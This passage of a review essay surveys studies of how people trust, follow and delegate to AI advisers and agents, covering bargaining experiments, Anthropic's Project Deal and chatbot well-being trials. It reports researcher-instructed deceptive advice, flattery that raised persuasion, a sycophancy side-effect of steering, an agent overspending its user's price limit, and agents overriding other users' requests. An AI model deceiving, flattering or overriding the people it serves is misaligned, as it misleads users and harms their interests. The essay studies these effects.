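A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, with feedback after every conversation. The participants were adults from an online research site who weren't told whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Their final answer matched the AI adviser's in 83% of conversations and the human adviser's in 65%. In the final conversation, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily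 be chance.

People may assume an AI is more competent than a stranger, and 94% of those with the AI adviser recognised that it was an AI. But the AI also wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The experiment did not test the same messages under both human and AI labels, so it cannot separate the effect of beliefs about the adviser from the effect of its arguments.

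Flattery may also have helped. An AI adviser that flattered the participant in its first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success, after the researchers allowed for how the participant had opened the conversation. This resembles the effect of a warm style on agreement, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Flattery was not essential, because GPT-5 used it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and still persuaded most people.

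People were probably persuaded more often in these experiments than they would be in ordinary use. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, had little personal stake in questions about physics, and had an adviser that was instructed to persuade them, although the researchers warned them that it might be wrong. Everyday chatbots make most of their mistakes without such instructions and are seldom wrong five times in a row, but their users seldom get immediate feedback.

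### Mistakes or deception

The researchers had instructed the model behind the advisers, GPT-4.5, to make the false claims, though it could answer the questions correctly. After the first experiment, participants rated two explanations for anything incorrect the adviser had written: that it had made errors or had wrong information, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer.

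| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Explanation: error (1–7) | Explanation: instructed to mislead (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.7 | 5.9 |

When the adviser had been wrong more often, people found both honest error and deception more likely, but on average they favoured neither explanation. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. The averages could also hide two groups, one sure of error and the other sure of deception. The consent form had mentioned that the study involved some deception, so these participants had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary users.

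An adviser that makes honest mistakes may still be worth listening to on a new question, but if it always argues for the wrong answer and there are only two options, the best response is to choose the opposite. In the third experiment, participants with feedback came close to doing this when the always-wrong adviser sent only one-line messages. Only 6% adopted its final answer, compared with 21% when it could explain itself.

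In the third experiment, participants who had conversations without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but they were no less likely to follow its advice.

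## Who hands decisions to an AI agent, and how they fare

People in the advice experiments made the final decision themselves. Much of the evidence on who is willing to let an AI decide for them comes from questionnaires. The best evidence on how people fare when they do comes from experiments in which AI agents bargained for them.

### Tasks people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers 45 possible uses of an AI agent in nine areas of life, from finding recipes and booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis and supporting someone in distress. The 289 respondents had all used AI before, and each judged one randomly selected use from each area. This produced about 2,600 judgements and let the researchers compare each person's answers across areas.

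Respondents were more willing to let an agent handle communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional matters. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent more, wanted AI to take the lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less automation when they thought it would make life less fulfilling. Privacy worries varied a good deal between areas but did not predict how much automation people wanted once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

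All of these are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. Wanting AI to take the lead in a task is nearly the same as wanting the task automated, so that correlation tells us little. Trust may make people willing to delegate, but people who want to be rid of a chore may also persuade themselves that the agent is trustworthy. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so no one actually delegated a task.

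The survey did not measure projection. Respondents rated how far an agent would serve their interests rather than its provider's, but that concerns a company's motives, and they had no actual agent whose choices they could predict. A respondent happy to let an agent book her flights may have assumed that it shared her dislike of long layovers, or she may have thought that booking flights is easy.

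### Expectations that carry over from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tracked what people believed about an AI while they used it. Its 240 participants used the same simulated system for three tasks, which were checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the system's output to have a fixed accuracy in each task. In each of 30 trials, participants either accepted the output or acted on their own. The paper calls accepting the output "delegation" and compares it to a programmer accepting a suggested line of code. This is a mild form of delegation, because participants made a new decision in every trial.

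Participants acted on their beliefs about the AI's accuracy but revised them only about half as much as Bayes's rule requires, which could lead to over-delegation. Suppose a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen it get eight out of ten answers right. She then sees it get only five of the next ten right. Under Bayes's rule, she should now expect it to be right 65% of the time (13 out of 20), but if she revises her belief by half as much, she will expect 72.5%. If she would be right 70% of the time on her own, she should stop delegating, but she will carry on. A user who started out too sceptical would keep working alone for too long.

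Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The user in the example, who overestimates the AI by 7.5 points, would therefore carry 2 or 3 points of that error into the next task.

The paper treats this carry-over as a mistake, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because if systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning trips, a user's experience with one task is evidence about the other. The right amount of carry-over depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated in real systems. Difficulty projection might produce the carry-over, since people who judge an AI by a single level of ability would expect success in one task to predict success in another. But a general impression that the system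 is good or bad could equally produce it.

People who were inclined to trust automation or knew more about AI expected more of the AI before they had seen it do anything. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how self-confidence affected reliance. According to its abstract, confident participants relied on the AI less than others with the same belief about its accuracy, but according to its introduction, self-confidence made no difference once the researchers had accounted for those beliefs.

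Expecting an AI to be accurate is different from expecting it to share one's values. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) provides only indirect evidence about the second expectation. The researchers varied how similar two simulated characters' values were, had the characters talk, and then had each rate its trust in the other. Pairs with more similar values gave higher ratings, whatever the language or topic. But language models played both characters, so the result may reflect only what the models had learned from human writing about trust. It cannot show whether a person would let an AI spend her money because it seemed to share her values.

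### When people keep the final decision

Many respondents to the survey of 45 uses wanted to keep the final say over an agent's work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) studied 50 professional analysts working under roughly this arrangement as they carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Such an analysis involves decisions about what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence, and often more than one answer is reasonable. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

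Because the assignment was random, the analysts cannot have agreed with the agent because both independently preferred the better option. If each choice had been between two equally attractive options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. The analysts therefore seem to have had much less influence over the analysis than their formal authority suggests.

It is less clear whether this harmed anybody. Where several options were defensible, the one the agent favoured may have been as good as any other, so following the agent was not necessarily over-reliance. However, someone who commissions an expert's analysis is partly paying for the expert's own judgement. An analyst who assumed that the agent had weighed the options as she would might have seen no need to weigh them again. Such projection is only one possible explanation for following the agent, since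 a persuasive argument or a wish to finish the job could have had the same effect.

### Writing instructions for an agent that bargains

The analysts could at least intervene, but when an agent acts alone, its user has to put her wishes into words beforehand. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied how well people do this. Each participant wrote instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent, which haggled with other participants' agents over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it.

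If two agents failed to agree, the seller would have to trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would have to pay a dealer $22,000. Any price in between made both better off, by a combined $4,000. At $20,500, for example, the seller gained $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. A participant's bonus was her average gain across the two roles divided by 1,000, so someone who made those two amounts would earn $2. Participants could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

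Participants earned money only for a good price, so they all had the same goal. In an ordinary sale, one buyer may pay more because she wants the car more or dislikes haggling, but such differences should not have affected the results here.

Imas and colleagues also had people bargain with one another over the same car, and found that the results varied at least as much between agents as between people, though one might expect agents to be more uniform because they do not get tired or embarrassed. Some of this variation is random, because a model given the same instructions twice will not bargain identically. But when the researchers matched each agent with different opponents, some people's agents did consistently better than others'.

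Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in results, while a numerical representation of their written instructions explained about 63%. The agents had no information about who wrote their instructions, yet the writers' gender and personality helped predict the agents' results. Some of these relationships were reversed among people who bargained for themselves, so a good bargainer who expected her agent to do equally well could have been badly wrong.

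Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own aims, and suggest it may become a new source of inequality. They compare instructions to a contract that cannot cover every contingency. For example, a seller might write that she wants a high price without explaining when to walk away, so the agent has to work that out itself.

Whenever two agents agree on a price, they divide the same $4,000, so every dollar a skilful writer gains comes from someone else. Only failed negotiations reduce the total, so a wide spread of results does not mean that people lost out on average.

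Projection might explain some of the poor instructions. A person who would refuse an insulting offer may assume that an agent would too, and so not think to tell it to. But participants could discover such gaps in their trial negotiations, and some may write less clearly than others or know less about bargaining. Participants also had to use an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether people with low machine fluency delegate too much.

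### A week of trading at Anthropic

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for people. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. One employee asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack for a week without consulting anyone.

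The agents had more than 500 items to trade and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. They traded a snowboard, 19 ping-pong balls and a broken folding bike, and two of them arranged a free day out with somebody's dog. People were broadly satisfied, and 46% were willing to pay for a similar service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, and trades in the copies did not count. In the real market and one copy, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two copies, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know which model represented them in each market or which market was real. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

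| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These price differences are fairly large compared with the median price of $12. Participants in the real market averaged 5.4 deals each, so the better prices would be worth roughly $14 to a typical person, not counting any extra deals. Some individual differences were much larger. The same broken bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

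Participants seemed not to notice the difference, rating deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06 on a fairness scale with a midpoint of 4. They also ranked their results from all four markets before learning which one was real. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

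Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off. The fairness ratings support this fairly well, but the ranking supports it less clearly. With only 28 people, the true share who prefer their results with Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The ranking is also the experiment's closest measure of welfare, because people judged everything their agent had bought and sold by their own preferences. Some may have overlooked the worse prices, while others may have noticed them but cared more about which items they got.

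A good price doesn't guarantee a good purchase either. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had matched his taste almost perfectly but didn't take into account that he had no use for a second one.

Anthropic did not measure projection, and participants did not predict how their agents would bargain or what they would buy. Participants also worked for Anthropic and had volunteered to let its AI trade for them, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how willing other people would be to do the same. Even so, people who cannot tell from the results whether an agent is good or poor have no obvious reason to stop using a poor one.

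### The model and the instructions

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so instructions of this kind may not make up for a weak model. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but mainly because those sellers had asked for higher prices in the first place.

The experiment was too small to establish that instructions matter less than the model. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions were an estimated 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, compared with 6.6 points for sellers who had Opus. Neither estimate is statistically significant. Given the published p-value, the effect of aggressive instructions could plausibly be anywhere from about −8 to 18 points. For buyers, the data are compatible with aggressive instructions saving as much as $3 an item, which is more than the estimated saving from Opus.

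Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, offers stronger evidence. Employees in six offices each brought in a book, talked to Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to swap the book for one they would enjoy. The researchers later re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's bargaining more than the instructions did.

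Imas and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their results depended heavily on the instructions and hardly changed with better models. Differences in set-up could explain this. In the car experiment, participants wrote and tested the instructions themselves and earned more if the instructions worked well, so their quality probably varied a great deal. In Project Deal, Anthropic based the instructions on a short interview. Anthropic also compared its most capable model with its smallest, and a smaller gap between models would presumably affect the results less.

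The penalty for having a weak agent also varies. In simulated retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. In Project Deal, the difference of $2.45 was about 12% of the average price. The Stanford article also describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user hoped to spend $500, so an agent may not follow even a clear instruction about price.

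Project Swap also measured how well the agents predicted people's preferences. Participants ranked ten books, and the researchers compared their rankings with those the agents produced after a five-minute chat. The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their users did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and attributes most of the market's shortcomings to the agents' limited information about people rather than to how they traded.

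The 61% measures how well the agents were aligned with their users' tastes. To find out whether users projected, researchers would also need to know what percentage users expected. A person who expected her agent to get 80% of the pairs right might let it choose her next ten books, when she would do better to spend a few minutes looking at them herself.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

People in these markets had little choice about how much to delegate. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let 243 people decide this on each turn of a trading game. They played in groups of three, and each player began with coloured chips. The colours were worth different amounts to different players, so a trade could benefit both sides, but players knew only what the chips were worth to themselves. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green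 ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game, an adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. In another, a coach commented on a move the player had planned. In the third, players could hand a turn to a delegate, whose move they could not overrule. Players could decline help on any turn, and did not know whether the others were using it. They earned $10 for about an hour, plus a bonus that depended on their gains and averaged $4.50.

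Afterwards, 44% said they would want the adviser if they played again, while 21% wanted no AI. But the groups gained most when a delegate was available. The table compares their gains with those of 72 groups that played without AI in an earlier study and achieved 54% of the largest possible total. "Manual" offers are those a player made without AI.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
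| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Offers made with its help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in group's share of possible gains | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Joint gain per accepted AI-assisted offer | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per accepted manual offer | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people prefer the adviser even though it helps them less, which would mean that they delegate too little. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The delegate's 8.4-point advantage has a p-value of 0.033, which rises to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help. The researchers also measured this advantage against groups they had recruited for an earlier study, and players may have changed since.

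The paper also reports gains for individuals, but these are calculated from the group's gain, so they add no independent evidence. Each player's average gain from having a delegate available, 2.8 points, is the group's 8.4 points divided by three players. The researchers then divide the 2.8 points by the 65% of players who used the delegate for at least one offer to get 4.3 points.

The estimate may be too high. Groups with a delegate available achieved about 62% of the possible gains, although they used it for only half of their offers. When AI agents played only against one another in simulations, they achieved 60%. Partial delegation might work better than complete delegation, but chance could explain such a small difference.

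Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. Human players in the earlier groups tended to make cautious, fair-looking trades, such as one chip for one chip. Players with an adviser or a coach could pull the AI's bolder proposals back towards this norm, but players with a delegate could not. Players ignored the coach especially often. Only about 30% changed an offer after its feedback, and when it recommended the opposite answer to somebody else's offer, players nearly always kept their original answer.

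The filter explains less of the difference between the delegate and the adviser. Players sent 71% of the adviser's proposed offers unchanged, and they used the adviser for more of their offers than they used the delegate. Accepted offers from the adviser were almost as numerous and as valuable as those from the delegate. The biggest difference was in the quality of the offers people made without AI, which were much better in the delegate games.

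Good offers from delegates may have encouraged other players to make better ones, though the researchers acknowledge that the adviser's offers were nearly as good and should then have had a similar effect. Players may also have handed over the turns they found hardest and made the easier offers themselves. Time may also have mattered, because the AI took about 10 of the 60 seconds players had for a proposal. This left them less time to consider the adviser's recommendation, while the delegate needed no further time from them.

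It is also uncertain whether individual players would have gained by delegating more. In the delegate games, players who never delegated an offer gained slightly more than those who did (21.8% of the possible total, compared with 20.1%). More skilful players may have preferred to play for themselves, so the difference does not show that delegating was a mistake. But if the benefits of delegating went largely to other players, a group could delegate too little even though each member had good reason to keep control.

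Players may also value control for its own sake. An extra 2.8 points in every game would have raised the average bonus by roughly 65 cents. A player who enjoyed bargaining, or disliked watching a program trade away her chips, could reasonably have given up that money, so preferring the adviser was not necessarily an error. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths task, by contrast, the success rates were known and participants had no obvious reason to care who solved the problems, so it was much clearer who had delegated too much.

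The players may also have underestimated the AI. The instructions deliberately omitted how well it performed, and players who trusted AI more before the game used it more (a correlation of about 0.25). One of those who wanted no AI wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". This group had been the least confident beforehand that they would play well, so overconfidence probably does not explain their refusal. Zhu and colleagues favour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. Earlier research found that this reluctance is weaker when people can change the output.

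Zhu and colleagues measured trust but not projection, and nobody predicted which trades the AI would propose. A player who expected it to make the same cautious swaps as she would had little reason to hand over her turn, so projection would have led her to delegate too little. The model by He and colleagues mainly predicts that projection leads people to delegate too much, because it usually treats an AI's differences from people as drawbacks. In the chip game, those differences were the AI's advantage. Whether projection encourages delegation may therefore depend on whether such differences would help or hurt the user.

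If everyone delegated, the result would also depend on how their agents worked together. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved sharing something, such as the money for a group food order. In all four test environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, and others overrode other users' requests. This is consistent with the result from the chip game, because that game compared agents with people bargaining for themselves. But a person deciding whether to use an agent for a shared task would need to predict both how well it will represent her and how it will deal with other people's agents.

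## Human-like attribution and users' well-being

Seeing an AI as a friend may affect a person's psychological well-being even if she never lets it make decisions for her. If she talks to it every evening, she might feel less lonely, or she might stop calling her human friends.

Three randomised trials followed people for three or four weeks and recorded both how they saw a chatbot and their well-being. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025) compared text and voice versions of ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of one model, ranging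 from cold and formal to warm and personal.

| | Guingrich and Graziano | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 183, of whom 155 finished | 981 | 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,820 finished |
| Length | 21 days | 28 days | Four weeks, weekdays only |
| Daily task | At least 10 minutes of chat or games | At least 5 minutes of chat | 5 to 10 minutes of chat |
| Assigned at random | Replika or word games | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; type of topic | Warmth of the chatbot; type of topic; whether it had a memory of earlier chats |
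| Group without AI | Yes | No | No |
| Main outcomes | Loneliness, social health, self-reported social effects | Loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence, problematic use | Attachment, emotional health, social health |

### A companion or a crossword

Only Guingrich and Graziano's trial can show what happens when people talk to a chatbot instead of doing something else. After three weeks, the Replika group and the word-game group did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a modest benefit or harm.

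The chatbot temporarily affected how much people wanted company. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after one week and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the study. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions asked whether participants wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. Participants might have agreed because the chatbot had made them more sociable or because it had left them unsatisfied.

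Replika was not especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey were still using it, while 40 of the 65 people in the word-game group were still playing word games. These participants had not sought out a companion, though, and people who do might find it harder to stop.

### More attachment, but no better health

To test the effects of human-like behaviour, Kirk and colleagues varied it by changing the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They trained a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to its activity and less so when subtracted. A relationship-seeking reply might include humour, personal disclosures, expressions of emotion or claims to have lived through something. The researchers could set the vector's strength precisely, and users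 could not easily undo its effect by asking for a different tone.

The table shows how people with the two warmer versions differed from people with the two colder ones. The first seven outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of the warmer versions |
|---|---|
| Sees the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Finds that AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 points |
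| Believes that AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings | +4.9 points |
| Feels understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Feels sad when the week's conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Relies on the chatbot's advice or wants to discuss problems with it | +2.7 points |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (anxiety, depression, general well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
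| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of all these results. The warmer versions made people more attached to the chatbot and more inclined to think of AI as conscious, but had almost no effect on their emotional and social health. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. But everyone in this comparison talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether any of them would have been better off without one.

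Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from Llama's default behaviour to that setting.

The warmer versions also lost much of their appeal. They were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which a person keeps wanting something she enjoys less and less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. They calculate that roughly 25% of people given a warmer version would show it, compared with 21% of those given a colder one, or one more person for every 23 given the warmer version.

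The 23% alone is not alarming, because a quarter of people would show the pattern by chance if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. The difference between the groups is better evidence of an effect, but the researchers tested only for an increase (p = 0.025), and a test for a difference in either direction would have given a borderline result. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but the warmer versions did not significantly raise the average rate.

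It is also uncertain how much of the attachment came from human-likeness. The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, and people may grow attached to a chatbot because it agrees with them. The topic of conversation also had an effect, with people assigned to discuss their emotions ending the month in slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to debate UK policy (−0.06 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.11 to −0.01).

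### Voice and text

After adjusting for how long people used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that those with a voice version were slightly less lonely than those with text (coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one). They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11). These differences are small on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence, but they run counter to what one might expect, which is that a voice would increase attachment by making a machine sound more like a person.

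Although people were randomly assigned to each version, adjusting for time spent makes the comparison less reliable. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while six minutes was typical for the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time therefore mixes the effect of the voice with differences between the people.

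Heavier users ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative without the chatbot causing any of the loneliness. Across the whole sample, loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly, but the study had no group that went without AI, so the season could explain either change.

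The results for human-like attribution are also correlations, and they are mixed. People who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less and were more dependent on it, and people who thought it shared their emotions were also more dependent. But those who thought it could recognise their troubles and show concern socialised more. Fang and colleagues asked about these perceptions only at the end, so growing dependence could have changed how people saw the chatbot. They offer the findings as hypotheses for later experiments. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a four-week study of 110 people who already used AI companions, the agency that users attributed to the AI was among the factors most closely correlated with its psychological impact.

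### Does anthropomorphism carry the effect?

Although Replika had no significant effect on social health overall, Guingrich and Graziano argue that anthropomorphism determines how much a chatbot affects a person's social life. They propose that people who want connection see more human qualities in the chatbot, and that seeing those qualities makes the chatbot influence their dealings with family and friends.

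On the first day, the researchers asked participants how much they wanted company, before participants knew which activity they would do. Each week, they asked how human-like Replika seemed and how harmful or helpful it had been for participants' social interactions and relationships. They scored the size of the reported effect and ignored its direction, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" received the same score.

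Participants who wanted more company at the start later tended to see Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier participants did not (0.03). Participants who saw it as more human-like tended to report larger social effects (0.52).

A mediation analysis combines the two links. For each unit increase in the wish for connection, anthropomorphism was 0.54 units higher. Among people with an equally strong wish for connection, reported social effects were 0.30 units larger for each unit increase in anthropomorphism. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.33). This is a little over half of the total association between the wish for connection and reported effects, which was 0.29.

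This arithmetic does not establish that anthropomorphism causes anything. The researchers randomly assigned people to Replika or word games, but they did not randomize people's wish for connection or their beliefs about Replika. Every number in the chain comes from comparing chatbot users with one another. The same indirect effect could arise if people who like AI in general rate Replika as both more human and more helpful, or if people begin to see Replika as human because they find it helpful.

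The word-game group gives a reason for doubt. Players who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported larger social effects, and this link was as strong for word games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30). It seems unlikely that attributing human qualities to a word game changes how someone gets on with their family. More probably, some people give high ratings to everything, or enthusiasm for an activity raises all of its ratings. The link between the wish for connection and anthropomorphism does look specific to the chatbot, because that wish predicted anthropomorphism of Replika (0.54) but hardly at all of the games (0.08).

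Guingrich and Graziano suggest that their finding may be cause for concern, but participants who anthropomorphised Replika to a greater degree mostly described its effects as helpful. They did not score significantly better or worse on the separate social health scale, so the effects they reported may have been small.

A stronger test of the second link would randomly assign people to chatbots that seem more or less human and then track their social lives. Kirk and colleagues did something close to this. Their warmer versions led people to see the chatbot as more of a friend, but there was no discernible change in users' social health. This counts against a large average effect of anthropomorphism, though anthropomorphism could still matter for particular people.

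### Loneliness and AI friends

Surveys can reach far more people than these trials, including people who chose an AI companion for themselves. In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) writes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

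Lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to. Time spent with an AI may also replace time with friends and make people lonelier. Or something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. For example, young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, and those who often talked to strangers or online-only friends tended to be lonelier than those who often talked to family or to friends they met in person. A teenager with few friends nearby might therefore be lonely and also talk to an AI, without either causing the other. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot distinguish between such explanations.

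The sign of the correlation also varies. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in the Chinese city of Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had little human company. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. Like Gallup's, this survey questioned people only once, so the direction of cause is also unclear.

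Researchers can learn more about the direction of causation by changing how much people use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and people who took it spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. Participants knew they were giving up AI, which may have influenced their answers about loneliness, but the reduction was still present two weeks after they resumed using it.

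Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Participants described asking other people for help during the break with tasks they would otherwise have delegated to AI. An AI may therefore make its users lonelier even if they see it purely as a tool, because they no longer need to ask other people for help.
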